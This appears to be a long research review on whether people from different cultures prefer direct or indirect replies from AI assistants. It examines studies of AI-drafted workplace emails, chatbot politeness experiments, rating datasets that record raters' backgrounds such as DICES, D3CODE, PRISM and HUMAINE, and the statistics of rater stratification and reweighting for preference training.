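This is good evidence that the two groups write differently to their bosses, but not that the Japanese group leaves more unsaid. An exploratory analysis traced the difference mainly to apologies, polite request forms and intensifiers such as "sincerely". The drafts have the same problem. Both drafts of the leave request contain the words "I am writing to request three days of leave". The high-context one also contains five apologies, but by the definition used here it is just as direct. The drafts of the refusal differ more in directness. One contains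 "I can't accept the proposal assignment at this time", while the other contains "I find it difficult to take this on" and a question about whether someone else could do it.

Translation may also have widened the gap. A bilingual coder scored English translations of the Japanese emails, checking them against the originals. Stock Japanese greetings, such as the one translated as "Thank you for your hard work", can read as gratitude in English, although a Japanese reader may barely notice them.

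Next, Sakai and colleagues measured how far each group's average score moved from its unaided level:

| | High-context draft | Low-context draft |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese workers | +0.23 | −3.70 |
| American workers | +4.90 | −0.53 |

Both groups moved much further when the draft's style did not match their culture. The researchers conclude that mismatched drafts are more disruptive than matched ones, which is true of the finished emails. But most of the pattern follows from how much of the drafts people kept, so the figures don't support the further inference that a mismatch makes people more suggestible.

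On average, 87% to 95% of the words in a finished email came from the draft. If someone keeps a share k of a draft, the finished email's score will be roughly a weighted average of the draft's score and the writer's own, so

shift ≈ k × (draft's score − writer's usual score)

Suppose that Japanese workers usually score 10 and Americans 6, that the high-context draft scores 10.5 and the low-context draft 5.5, and that everyone keeps 90% of whichever draft they get. Japanese workers' scores will then shift by 0.45 with the high-context draft and by 4.05 with the low-context one, while Americans' scores will shift by 4.05 with the high-context draft and by 0.45 with the low-context one. The mismatched draft produces a shift nine times as large because it is further from the writer's usual score, even though everyone treats every draft in the same way.

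The researchers selected drafts in a way that made these distances larger. They had GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash write drafts for nine scenarios, prompting each model in both English and Japanese. For each type of email, they kept the scenario with the widest spread in scores and used its highest- and lowest-scoring drafts. This is a reasonable way to test whether drafts can have any effect, but it overstates the effect of an ordinary draft.

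The distance between a group's two AI-assisted averages helps to separate the arithmetic from any real cultural difference, because the writers' starting point cancels out of the formula, leaving the drafts and how much people kept. That distance was 5.43 markers for the Americans and 3.93 for the Japanese. The difference of 1.50 is the interaction between culture and draft in the researchers' statistical model. So the choice of draft did change the Japanese emails less. One reason may be that the Japanese workers edited the low-context drafts more, keeping 87% compared with 90% for the high-context ones, while the Americans kept about 94% of both. Sakai and colleagues suggest that apologising too little to a Japanese superior is riskier than apologising too much to an American one.

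The analysis covers only participants who generated both drafts, so it leaves out people who didn't want the help. Among eligible participants, 96.6% of the Japanese generated both, but only 64% of the Americans did. Some of the Americans who declined said they wanted to write in their own voice.

### What users keep and what they prefer

Afterwards, participants said which of their two drafts had felt more natural or appropriate. Of the 86 Japanese workers, 42 chose the high-context draft and 16 the low-context one. The Americans were more evenly divided, with 27 for the low-context draft, 20 for the high-context draft and 36 who found both equally natural.

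In the cross-cultural work with recent language models, these answers are about the closest thing to a pairwise comparison. If everyone without a preference had picked at random, the low-context draft would have won about 54% of the Americans' comparisons and 35% of the Japanese workers'. That gap is much smaller than the one in the two-group example, which uses 80% and 30%, and the American majority is slim.

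With these figures in the two-group example, a pool of 60% Americans and 40% Japanese would choose the low-context draft in 0.6 × 0.54 + 0.4 × 0.35, or about 46%, of comparisons. With β at 0.1, the trained policy would then write in that style only about 19% of the time. The smaller group's preference would prevail because it is stronger. This is only an illustration, because each participant compared drafts from two different scenarios, such as a refusal and a request for leave. Participants were also judging text to send to a boss under their own name, not how they want an assistant to talk to them.

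The answers also suggest that developers should be careful about learning preferences from how users edit a draft. The Japanese workers who had a favourite preferred the high-context draft by more than two to one, but the share of draft text in their emails differed by only about three and a half percentage points between the two styles. A developer who saw only the edits could easily conclude that style hardly mattered to them.

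Japanese readers may also care about aspects of style other than directness. In *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity*, Tenzer, Abidi and Feuerriegel (2025) had GPT-4.5 translate five American workplace emails into Japanese with three different prompts. The first only asked for a translation, the second also described the sender and the Japanese recipient, and the third added an explanation of Japanese business etiquette, including the advice to be indirect. Fifty native speakers rated, on a seven-point scale, how appropriate the tone of each translation was. The average rose from 5.52 with the first prompt to 5.72 with the second and 5.83 with the third.

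When Tenzer and colleagues coded the translations, however, they found little systematic change in directness. With more guidance, the model used surnames and job titles, strengthened its apologies and thanks, and added modest remarks about the sender. The readers' higher ratings therefore probably reflect formality and humility more than indirectness. A reward model trained on such ratings might favour drafts that apologise more but still state every criticism outright.

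### Blunt and polite chatbots in one country

Experiments within a single country show how much style matters to people who, on Hall's account, ought to like directness, though they can't show whether cultures differ. In *Polite But Boring?*, Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026) asked 158 people in the United States to play someone about to ignore good advice, for instance by ordering fast food after a diagnosis of high blood pressure. A GPT-4o chatbot then sent messages meant to change their minds, in one of three styles. A direct message might read "You should not eat a large pizza with extra cheese." A polite one might start "I respect your choice, but have you considered trying a lighter meal". In the third style, which the researchers call verbal leakage, the chatbot seemed to let its disapproval slip before correcting itself.

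The polite chatbot did better than the direct one on most measures. On seven-point scales, it made people less angry (1.73 against 2.45), seemed less of a threat to their freedom (2.00 against 2.75) and was more persuasive (3.44 against 2.62). But people found it less surprising, and some described it as boring. The slips in the third style surprised people more than politeness did and irritated them about as much as directness.

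If paid American raters reacted the same way, they would mostly choose the polite message. That wouldn't mean they preferred hints, because the polite chatbot still makes its recommendation clear, while the direct one gives orders without any reason or kindness. A chatbot can be direct without giving orders, for example by saying "That pizza has more salt than your doctor recommends", but Cox and colleagues didn't test a reply like that.

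In another American study, *Mind the Style* (Derner, Kučera and colleagues, 2026), 312 people used a chatbot that guided them to an embassy on a map. The friendly version was warm and encouraging, while the "direct" version was mainly brief and businesslike. Users of the friendly version rated the conversation about six points higher on a scale from 19 to 133, and 76% of them found the embassy, compared with 62% of those who used the direct version.

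Warmth alone may not explain why more people succeeded with the friendly chatbot. Derner and colleagues had also set it up to repeat its instructions when users seemed confused, which would help anyone find a building. Both versions gave literal directions along the same route, so users didn't have to infer what either one meant. Another 158 people, who followed plain written instructions without a chatbot, did best.

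Higher ratings don't always go with better results, either. Cox and colleagues mention an earlier study of robots that encouraged people to exercise. Participants saw the polite robots as friendly but sometimes disingenuous, and exercised harder with impolite ones. Raters who compare two messages on a screen don't do the exercise, so their ratings don't measure this effect.

### The missing comparison

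A search found no experiments in which people from several countries rate direct and indirect replies from current chat models, though one may exist. The Germany–Japan study had the right structure, but its agent followed a fixed script. Sakai and colleagues used recent models, but to write emails on the user's behalf. The American chatbot experiments had no comparison group from another country.

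*Culturally-Aware Conversations* (Havaldar, Rai and colleagues, 2025) is the nearest substitute. OpenAI's o3 model wrote 48 short English conversations for the study, each with five possible replies that made roughly the same point in different styles. The situations included giving critical feedback, and the speakers included bosses and employees, friends, and husbands and wives. Annotators from the United States, India, China, Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands, Mexico and Nigeria chose the reply that best suited their own norms. Havaldar and colleagues report that Dutch annotators favoured directness and that the relationship between the speakers also mattered. Indian annotators, for example, expected more gratitude at work than within a family.

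The speakers in these conversations are all people, so a Dutch annotator's choice reflects how they think a Dutch boss should talk to an employee and is weak evidence of what they would want from a chatbot. The researchers also had only 24 annotators, three from each country, and used each trio's choices to estimate the range of styles that the whole country accepts. One unusually blunt Dutch annotator could therefore have made the Netherlands look direct.

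## Rating datasets that record raters' backgrounds

Some datasets record where each rater lives or was born alongside their ratings. With enough raters, researchers can estimate how much disagreement is associated with culture after accounting for differences between people from the same place. In most of these datasets, raters judge whether a text is safe or offensive, so the results can show that culture affects those judgments but not whether it affects preferences for directness.

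### Why small datasets can't settle the question

In HateXplain, a dataset of social media posts, three crowdworkers labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal and highlighted the words behind their choices. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) found in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* that in 43% of the posts the crowdworkers disagreed on, all three thought the post was harmful but they split between "hateful" and "offensive". In 58% of the pairs who split this way, at least half of the highlighted words were the same, so they had apparently noticed the same things but distinguished "hateful" from "offensive" differently. HateXplain doesn't record the crowdworkers' backgrounds, so nobody can tell whether these differences reflect culture or personal judgement.

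Recording backgrounds doesn't help much if there are only a few raters. For *DIASAFETY-CC*, Ajayi, Arcan and Buitelaar had three Nigerians and three Indians relabel 1,095 short chatbot dialogues from an earlier, Western-made dataset. Under the new labels, 88% of the dialogues were unsafe, compared with 46% originally. Cultural differences may not explain all of the increase, because three votes out of six were enough to label a dialogue unsafe, and software had produced many of the original labels. With three people per country, one strict rater can also make a country look strict.

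### Three larger datasets

*D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) makes the widest comparison, using ratings from 4,309 people in 21 countries of how offensive 4,554 English social media comments were. Each person rated 40 comments on a five-point scale. The researchers grouped the countries into eight regions and had at least three people from every region rate each comment. They picked half of the comments because earlier raters were likely to have disagreed about them, so the dataset overstates how much people disagree about ordinary text.

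*Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, a 2023 paper from the same project, reports significant differences in average ratings between 25 of the 28 pairs of regions. On a scale from 0 to 4, raters in Egypt, Brazil, India and Argentina averaged above 1.2, while raters in China averaged below 0.6.

Raters from the same region disagreed with each other almost as much as with outsiders. Davani and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.14 within regions and from 0.09 to 0.11 between raters from different regions. North Americans agreed with each other about 1.3 times as much as they agreed with everyone else. For the group of countries around China, the ratio was 1.0, so raters from there agreed with each other no more than with outsiders.

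*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) contains safety ratings of conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. One part, DICES-990, has 990 conversations with 60 to 70 ratings each, from 173 raters in the United States and India. The other part, DICES-350, has 350 conversations, and 123 American raters judged all of them. This allows comparisons between age and ethnic groups but not between countries.

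Differences between countries are also easy to confuse with differences in how raters were hired. In an earlier study of chatbot safety ratings, *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data*, Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2023) found that ratings differed significantly between annotation platforms as well as between regions. Training may affect ratings too. In DICES-350, safety experts disagreed with the majority of ordinary raters on 34% of the conversations, usually because the experts considered the conversation unsafe and the majority didn't.

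PRISM is the closest of the three to the data that companies use to train assistants. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries to hold their own conversations with language models. Up to four of the 21 models answered a participant's first message. The participant then rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the researchers recorded the slider's position as a score from 1 to 100.

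Kirk and colleagues ranked the models by these scores and found that the ranking depended on where participants came from. Compared with the overall ranking, Llama-7b dropped seven places in Asia and Mistral-7b gained seven in Africa. Some of this difference may be chance, since random samples of 100 participants also gave very different rankings. Some may also reflect what people talked about. Zephyr-7b, for example, did well in conversations about controversial subjects but not when participants could talk about anything.

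The second problem is that PRISM's participants rated replies to their own messages, so a lower average score in one country could mean stricter raters, harder questions or worse replies. The participants don't seem to have scored their own conversations too generously, though. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, a 2026 study, outside raters scored a sample of the replies, and their average differed from the participants' by less than half a point out of 100.

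### How much variation follows culture

*Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) provides the best estimate of how much disagreement is related to culture. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo examined 1,062 candidate records from a literature search and found only eight datasets that reported both raters' demographics and where the raters came from. These are PRISM, D3CODE and DICES-990; DIVE and CulturalFrames, which contain ratings of AI-generated images; NLPositionality and CREHate, which are about hate speech; and Severity, which contains ratings of how upsetting various harmful topics are.

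To group countries by culture, they used the Inglehart–Welzel map, which the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel based on the World Values Survey. One axis runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular ones. The other runs from survival values, which stress physical and economic security, to self-expression values, which include tolerance and a say in public decisions. The map also sorts countries into zones with similar values and histories. These zones don't always match geography. The Philippines, for example, is in the Latin American zone.

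A zone is a rough proxy for a rater's culture. When a dataset offered a choice, Saakyan and colleagues preferred country of birth or longest residence to current residence, because recent migrants may not have taken on local norms. They trusted nationality less, since crowdworkers with two passports may report whichever nationality earns them more. In PRISM, country of birth did predict safety ratings slightly better than country of residence.

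They then fitted multilevel models, which estimate several sources of variation at once. In simplified form,

rating = overall average + item effect + rater effect + group effect + residual

The item effect is how harmful people in general find a comment or reply. The rater effect is one person's tendency to be strict or lenient, and the group effect is the part of that tendency shared by people from the same cultural zone. The residual is everything else, including inconsistency in a person's own ratings. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes 44 cases in PRISM in which a person rated the same reply to the same prompt twice and gave scores 15 to 90 points apart.

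To measure the role of culture, Saakyan and colleagues first fitted the model without group effects and recorded how much personal strictness varied between raters. They then added the cultural zones, which reduced this variance by an average of 5.1% across the eight datasets.

| Dataset | Did people from different places rate the same items? | Between-rater variance explained by cultural zone | Did zone add to demographics? |
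|---|---|---|---|
| CulturalFrames | No | 18.4% | Yes |
| DICES-990 | Yes | 7.6% | Yes |
| D3CODE | Yes | 5.2% | Yes |
| Severity | Yes | 3.3% | Yes |
| DIVE | Yes, but unbalanced | 2.6% | No |
| NLPositionality | Yes, but 97% came from one zone | 1.7% | No |
| PRISM | No | 1.4% | Yes |
| CREHate | Yes | 0.4% | Yes |

The average depends heavily on CulturalFrames and falls to 3.2% without it. Raters in each country judged a different set of images in that dataset, so some of its 18.4% could come from the images.

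The last column shows whether cultural zone still improved the model significantly after the researchers accounted for age, gender and, where available, ethnicity. It did in six of the eight datasets. In DIVE, the improvement was significant only without these controls. All of DIVE's raters lived in the United Kingdom or the United States, and for those born elsewhere, ethnicity and country of birth overlap so much that the model may not be able to separate them. D3CODE didn't record ethnicity, so some of its 5.2% may not be specific to culture.

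### Clear for groups, weak for individuals

A difference between groups can be very clear even if it explains only 5% of the variance between raters. If two equally large groups differ in average strictness and this difference accounts for 5% of the variance, their averages are about 0.46 within-group standard deviations apart. With 500 raters in each group, that gap is more than seven times its standard error, so it would almost never arise by chance.

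The same gap is little help in judging a particular person. If strictness follows a bell curve, a random member of the stricter group will be stricter than a random member of the other group only about 63% of the time. Someone who used only raters' group to guess whether they were strict or lenient would be right about 59% of the time.

The two-group example assumes a much stronger connection. If each rater in it always made the same choice, group membership would account for 25% of the variance between raters. To lower that to 5% without changing the overall result, group A would have to choose the direct reply about 69% of the time and group B about 47%. A policy that always gave group B hints would then disappoint nearly half of its members.

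Demographic information has had mixed results in predicting individual ratings. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, added demographic groups to models that already learned each rater's habits, and found no significant improvement in predicting which texts people would call toxic. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) reports a 10% improvement from demographic information and 22% when the researchers added raters' answers to a survey. These findings are compatible if group membership mainly helps when a developer knows nothing else about a person. Once someone has rated a few dozen replies, those ratings probably predict their later ones better than their nationality does.

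A group effect can also matter far more for some items than others. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) analysed sexism labels for tweets and attributed 92% of the variance to differences between the tweets. Yet the odds that a Black annotator would call a given tweet sexist were 5.5 times those for a White annotator. If White annotators had a 1% chance of calling a tweet sexist, Black annotators would have about a 5% chance. If White annotators had a 99% chance, the two groups would barely differ. But if White annotators had a 50% chance, Black annotators would have about an 85% chance. The odds ratio is the same in all three cases, but it changes the majority's verdict only for the borderline tweet.

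### Items that only one group considers unsafe

To find such items, Saakyan and colleagues divided the Inglehart–Welzel map into four quadrants, one for each combination of values. They called an item culturally sensitive if a majority in exactly one quadrant would probably consider it unsafe. If a developer recruited nobody from that quadrant, the item would pass as safe. In most of the six datasets where this test was possible, between 11% and 14% of the items were culturally sensitive. Severity, with only 3%, lowered the average to 10.5%.

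For example, none of the eight raters from the secular, self-expression quadrant found a comment criticising the Catholic Church offensive, but all five from the traditional, self-expression quadrant did. For each quadrant, the researchers first treated every possible rate of "unsafe" votes as equally likely, then updated on the votes. This gives a 98% probability that most people in the traditional quadrant would object and a 0.2% probability that most in the secular quadrant would. Multiplying 0.98 by 0.998, the probability that most people in the secular quadrant would not object, gives a score of about 0.98, well above the cutoff of 0.5.

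Most cases are much less clear. If two of three raters in one quadrant consider an item unsafe and none of three in another do, the score is 0.64 and the item counts as culturally sensitive, even though one rater changing their mind could disqualify it. If every rater in both quadrants were equally likely to vote either way, about 22% of items with three raters per quadrant would qualify by chance. Raising the cutoff to 0.7 reduces the average share of items that qualify across the datasets from 10.5% to 3.4%.

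DICES-990 is the most convincing case because it has about 50 usable ratings per conversation. With the stricter cutoff, 7.5% of its conversations still qualify. Totals from the researchers' appendix suggest that most Indian raters would consider 223 of the 990 conversations unsafe, and most American raters 127. A developer who tested a chatbot only on Americans would miss a fair number of answers that Indian users find unsafe, whereas answers that only Americans find unsafe are much rarer.

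### Language models as stand-in raters

Since recruiting people from every quadrant is expensive, Saakyan and colleagues tested whether language models could stand in for them. They trained two small models on the human ratings and prompted two others, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano, to imitate raters from each quadrant. The models had to predict which quadrants would consider an item unsafe. They beat a baseline that always answers "unsafe" on DICES-990 and CREHate, but not consistently on D3CODE, the only one of the three datasets with all four quadrants. The prompted models were small and ran with little reasoning, so stronger ones might do better.

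The researchers were more optimistic about using models to find culturally sensitive items, which people could then rate. They mixed these items with an equal number that every quadrant considered safe and measured performance with the F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms. The two trained models scored 0.71 and 0.72, compared with 0.67 for flagging every item. Models trained on D3CODE also could not find the sensitive items in the other datasets, so this approach would save a developer very little work.

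### Strictness and preference

Most of these results are about strictness, which doesn't by itself affect which of two replies a rater prefers. In the multilevel model, the group effect adds the same amount to all of a person's ratings. If Indian raters score every reply ten points lower than American raters, both groups will still choose the same reply in a pairwise comparison. Some of the gaps between countries may reflect differences in how readily people use the top of a scale rather than in how offensive they find the replies.

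Groups prefer different replies only if they react differently to the same feature. The safety data show some signs of this. In CREHate, raters from the secular, survival quadrant considered about 50% of posts hateful overall, compared with 45% for raters from the secular, self-expression quadrant. But when a post congratulated Uganda on fighting homosexuality, only one of five raters from the survival quadrant considered it hateful, compared with 11 of 15 from the self-expression quadrant. This fits the difference in values that the map describes, but it is only one post, which the researchers chose as an illustration.

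Values about religion and sexuality may have little to do with directness. The map puts South Korea and China in the same zone, but Chen and Wang found that Korean and Chinese students adjusted their directness with acquaintances in nearly opposite ways. People everywhere might agree that a death threat is worse than an insult, but there is no comparable reason to expect them to agree on whether a blunt reply is better than a gentle one. Culture could therefore matter more or less for directness than for safety.

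### Disagreements about style

In ordinary preference data, many disagreements are about style. Zhang and colleagues found disagreements about length, formatting and aesthetic taste in two datasets. Formatting played a part in 20% of the sampled disagreements in MultiPref and 32% in HelpSteer2, and aesthetic taste played a part in 14% and 22%.

The category closest to directness covers pairs in which both replies refuse or push back. It accounted for 20% of the sampled disagreements in MultiPref and none in HelpSteer2. In one example, a user asks why Latinos are privileged. One reply gently says that anyone can experience both privilege and oppression, while the other says outright that the user's assumption is wrong. Raters who disagree about this pair may well disagree about how plainly a chatbot should correct people. But the study didn't compare raters by background, so it can't show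 whether such preferences vary by culture.

A developer can detect that a pair of replies divides raters without knowing who the raters are. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models to predict a range of rewards for each reply instead of a single number. These models were better than standard ones at distinguishing pairs that divided raters from pairs they agreed on, scoring 0.16 higher on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A developer could use them to find out that a blunt reply is divisive, but not which users would want it.

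### Style in PRISM

PRISM records both raters' backgrounds and their preferences, so it could in principle be used to connect the two. Its replies vary in tone. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) found that one reply was noticeably more polite than the other in 58% of PRISM's comparisons, against 34% in MultiPref, another preference dataset. One reply was more evasive in 30% of PRISM's comparisons, against 8% in MultiPref. These figures combine participants from all countries, and neither politeness nor evasiveness is the same as indirectness.

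Kirk and colleagues tested whether features such as length, formatting and refusals explained the scores. Participants gave lower scores to refusals and, to a lesser extent, to replies with phrases like "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions." Together, the features tested explained only 6% of the variation in scores. The researchers didn't measure directness, and they told the models to keep replies to 50 words or fewer, which leaves little room to soften bad news.

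What people say they want may also differ from what they choose. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) compared the reasons that HelpSteer2 raters gave for particular choices with PRISM participants' general statements about how AI should behave. The HelpSteer2 raters heavily emphasized directness, in the paper's sense of answering the question correctly and straight away, while the PRISM participants mentioned tone and fairness more often. A survey that asks people how a chatbot should talk could therefore overstate how much tone matters when they choose between replies.

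*Convergence, Reciprocity, and Asymmetry* (Chang and Wang, 2025) comes closest among studies of PRISM to comparing communication styles across cultures. It measured how closely users and chatbots matched each other's use of 112 categories of words, and compared countries on six cultural dimensions. Only power distance, which is how far people accept hierarchy, had a significant effect, and only on words of obligation such as "must" and "need". Users from countries with higher power distance and their chatbots matched each other more closely on these words.

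This is weak evidence of a cultural difference. With 112 categories and six dimensions, chance would produce about 0.2 results this strong (p = 0.0003), so it could easily be a coincidence. Matching a user's wording also doesn't show that the user prefers it, because a chatbot that repeats a user's "must" may be copying the question, and the user may not like the reply any better for it.

None of these studies compares how direct people from different regions prefer replies to be. Researchers could make this comparison by scoring each PRISM reply for directness and letting the effect of directness on ratings vary between groups in the multilevel model. This would show whether, for example, directness raises Mexican participants' ratings more than Australians', even if one group gives lower ratings overall.

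However, many countries have too few participants for this. PRISM has only nine participants from India, nine from Japan and one from Brazil, according to *PLURAL* (2026), which introduces another multi-country dataset. In 2026, researchers trained country-specific reward models on PRISM for seven countries, none in East Asia. Community Alignment, a 2025 dataset with 3,603 raters, covers the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, so researchers can't use it to test the usual predictions about Japan, Korea or China either.

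## Sampling raters and choosing what they compare

Before collecting ratings, a developer has to decide whom to recruit and which replies to show them. Rater stratification addresses the first choice by recruiting raters, or reweighting their ratings, so that each named group counts for a chosen share of the data. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) likens building a preference dataset to conducting a survey, and most of the methods come from survey research.

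### Whom the raters represent

The right mix of raters depends on what the ratings are for. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. They can extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to decide, provide evidence about facts or about what a community prefers, or hold the authority to decide collectively how the system should behave. A company needs raters who resemble its users if it wants to learn what those users like, but not if it wants raters to apply its style guide.

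Coyne recommends splitting a rating task into separate questions and choosing a role for each. This works well for the meal-kit plan. A rater who can do the sum should decide whether the company loses six dollars on every box, since that is a matter of fact. The users' views count on whether the assistant should say so outright, which is a matter of preference.

The role also determines which quality checks make sense. Developers often compare raters' answers with the designers' own or with those of other raters. If the "correct" answer to the meal-kit comparison were the direct reply, members of group B would fail 70% of the time, and dropping those who failed would leave a pool made up mostly of group A. An attention test in which only one reply is relevant to the prompt catches careless raters without skewing the pool this way.

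### Quotas and identifiers

After choosing the target population, the developer picks a cultural proxy, such as country of birth, and sets a quota for each group. Crossing several traits quickly increases the number of raters needed. Eight cultural zones, three age bands and two genders make 48 cells, which would require 1,440 people at 30 raters per cell. None of the eight datasets that Saakyan and colleagues examined stratified raters by both culture and demographics.

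Setting quotas for one trait at a time is easier than setting them for combinations of traits. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) drew a panel from PRISM's raters with a lottery like those that select citizens' assemblies. It set quotas for seven traits, including age, education and religion, to match the US adult population. The largest panel that met them had 145 of the 1,394 available raters. Separate quotas don't control combinations, so a panel could have enough young people and enough Catholics but no young Catholics.

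They also leave out any trait the developer didn't list. Country was not one of the seven traits, and only 56 of the 145 panel members came from PRISM's American sample. If culture affects ratings, a panel can match the United States on the listed traits and still not rate as Americans would.

Raters from every group should judge the same pairs of replies. Otherwise, a gap between groups could come from differences in the pairs they saw. The dataset should keep an anonymous identifier for each rater, because some people rate much more than others. If group A made up 60% of the raters and its members worked twice as fast as those in group B, group A would supply 75% of the ratings, and the direct reply would win 67.5% of comparisons instead of 60%. With identifiers, a developer can average each person's ratings first so that everyone counts equally, as Sana and colleagues did for their panel.

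Identifiers also prevent false confidence, because fifty ratings from one person are weaker evidence about a group than one rating from each of fifty people. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* by resampling existing datasets to see how easily they could tell a good model from a slightly worse one. With 5,000 ratings from DICES-350, the p-value for a difference in accuracy was 0.019 when they ignored who had given each rating and 0.045 when they tracked raters across conversations. In another dataset, where a different set of people had rated each batch of 20 comments, accounting for the batches raised the number of ratings needed from 500 to 2,500.

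Three to five raters per item is common, which is too few to compare groups. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai et al., 2025) collected 25 judgements on each pair of replies to open-ended questions, and the raters often disagreed. Even 25 judgements, split evenly among five cultural groups, would give only five per group.

### Reweighting the two groups

When a developer already has ratings from the wrong mix of people, reweighting can correct the shares. Each rating gets the weight

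weight = group's share of the target population / group's share of the rater pool

Suppose that group A makes up 60% of the raters in the two-group example but only 30% of the users. Ratings from group A then get a weight of 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, and ratings from group B get 0.7/0.4 = 1.75. The direct reply's share of the weighted comparisons is

0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 + 1.75 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.24 + 0.21 = 0.45

so the hint now wins. The correction makes the estimate less precise, because it relies more heavily on the smaller part of the pool. A standard approximation in survey statistics gives the effective number of ratings as the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares. For 600 ratings from group A and 400 from group B, that is

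(600 × 0.5 + 400 × 1.75)² / (600 × 0.5² + 400 × 1.75²) = 1,000,000 / 1,375 ≈ 727

Losing about a quarter of the information is tolerable. But if only 20 of the 1,000 ratings came from group B, each would need a weight of 35, and the effective number of ratings would fall to about 41. Reweighting can't make up for missing raters, so quotas during recruitment are better when a developer can afford them.

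Reweighting changes which style a single pooled reward favours, but the reward can still favour only one. With β at 0.1, the policy goes from being direct 98% of the time to 12%, so group B now usually gets the hint and group A rarely gets the direct reply. The chance that a random user receives the style they would have chosen rises from 45% to 54%. No choice of weights could raise it above 55%, because only 55% of users' choices favour the hint. Stratification is worth doing for those nine points, but it doesn't resolve the disagreement.

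The training results of Sana and colleagues also suggest a modest benefit. They fine-tuned Llama models on PRISM in several ways and had GPT-5.2 judge the answers against 75 principles that about 1,000 American adults had helped write. The largest model, trained on everyone's ratings with weights from the lottery, beat its unweighted counterpart in 52% of comparisons. A version trained only on the 145-person panel's ratings, a tenth of the data, beat the same unweighted model in 62%.

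The 62% probably overstates the value of representative raters. Sana and colleagues prove that the weighted objective equals the panel objective averaged over every panel the lottery could draw, so both methods target the same population. The extra ten points more likely came from the panel they happened to draw, or from repeated training on a smaller dataset. They retrained the panel model for fewer steps, which narrowed its lead only slightly, but they did not draw a second panel.

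### HUMAINE's census weights

The recruitment company Prolific stratified its raters on a much larger scale in HUMAINE, an evaluation of 28 language models (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026, *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*). It recruited 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom, with quotas for 22 groups defined by country together with age, ethnicity or politics. Participants talked to two anonymous models at once about a topic of their choice. After at least three exchanges, they picked the better model or declared a tie, both overall and on four qualities such as communication style.

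Petrova and colleagues fitted an extended Bradley–Terry model that allows for ties. It gives each language model an overall score, plus an adjustment for each age, ethnic and political group. They then used census data to calculate

population score = overall score + (1/√3) × (average age adjustment + average ethnicity adjustment + average political adjustment)

where each average weights the groups by their share of the population. The factor 1/√3 keeps three sets of adjustments on about the same scale as one. Recruiting many people from a small group makes its preferences measurable, but the census weights then reduce its influence to its share of the population. The weights make the ranking representative without protecting minorities from being outvoted.

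Preferences differed most by age. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those 55 and over. Gemini 2.5 Pro is still first on the weighted leaderboard, with a 95.6% probability of being the best model.

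HUMAINE covers only two countries, both English-speaking, so it can't show how culture affects preferences, but it does suggest that a developer who stratifies raters by country should also match their ages. In the Community Alignment dataset, 74% of the Indian raters are aged 18 to 34, compared with 42% of the Americans, so an apparent difference between the countries could partly be a difference between age groups.

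Even a large dataset can have too few votes from small groups. A later version of HUMAINE has 174,000 votes. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) analyses a part of it covering 15 models, in which the largest ethnic group cast 14,266 votes and the smallest cast 1,392. Fifteen models form 105 pairs, so the smallest group averages about 13 votes per pair.

### Wide variation within countries

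The largest study of how people in different countries choose among chatbot replies is the survey that Meta's researchers ran before building the Community Alignment dataset. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* reports that the polling company YouGov recruited a nationally representative sample of 3,000 adults in each of the dataset's five countries. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or writing help, and chose among four replies to each. One was the default reply from Meta's Llama 3.3 model. The researchers selected the other three to express opposite values and a balance between them, mostly on the two dimensions of the Inglehart–Welzel map.

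In every country, people's average choices clustered around the balanced position but spread widely in all directions. The map's dimensions did not explain differences between these countries. The researchers suggest that everyday prompts don't bring out the disagreements about religion and sexuality that the map is based on. Developers therefore have reason to doubt that quotas by cultural zone would separate people with different tastes in ordinary replies.

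Some of the spread is probably random. The main analysis excludes every case in which someone chose the default reply. Americans chose it 61% of the time and Indians 35%, so the exclusion also removes this difference between the countries. If the two dimensions had equal numbers of prompts, a typical American's score on each is an average of about three choices, and such averages would vary from person to person even if everyone had the same tastes.

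The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same prompts. In English, nearly all the answers leaned towards secular and self-expression values. The models' scores matched those of only 41% of people, counting a person as matched if they scored at least as high as the lowest-scoring model on both dimensions. This figure is better evidence that the models resemble each other than that the other 59% of people disliked their answers. Americans still picked the default reply far more often than the 25% that chance would produce.

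### Preferences for replies that nobody sees

That resemblance limits what ratings can reveal. Suppose that a reply's reward depends partly on its directness, d, and that w is how much a group of raters values directness. Under the Bradley–Terry model, their choice between two replies depends on

r₁ − r₂ = w × (d₁ − d₂) + differences in everything else

If both replies are equally direct, d₁ − d₂ is zero and w disappears from the equation. Developers can't use such comparisons to learn whether the raters like directness, no matter how many they collect or how carefully they choose the raters.

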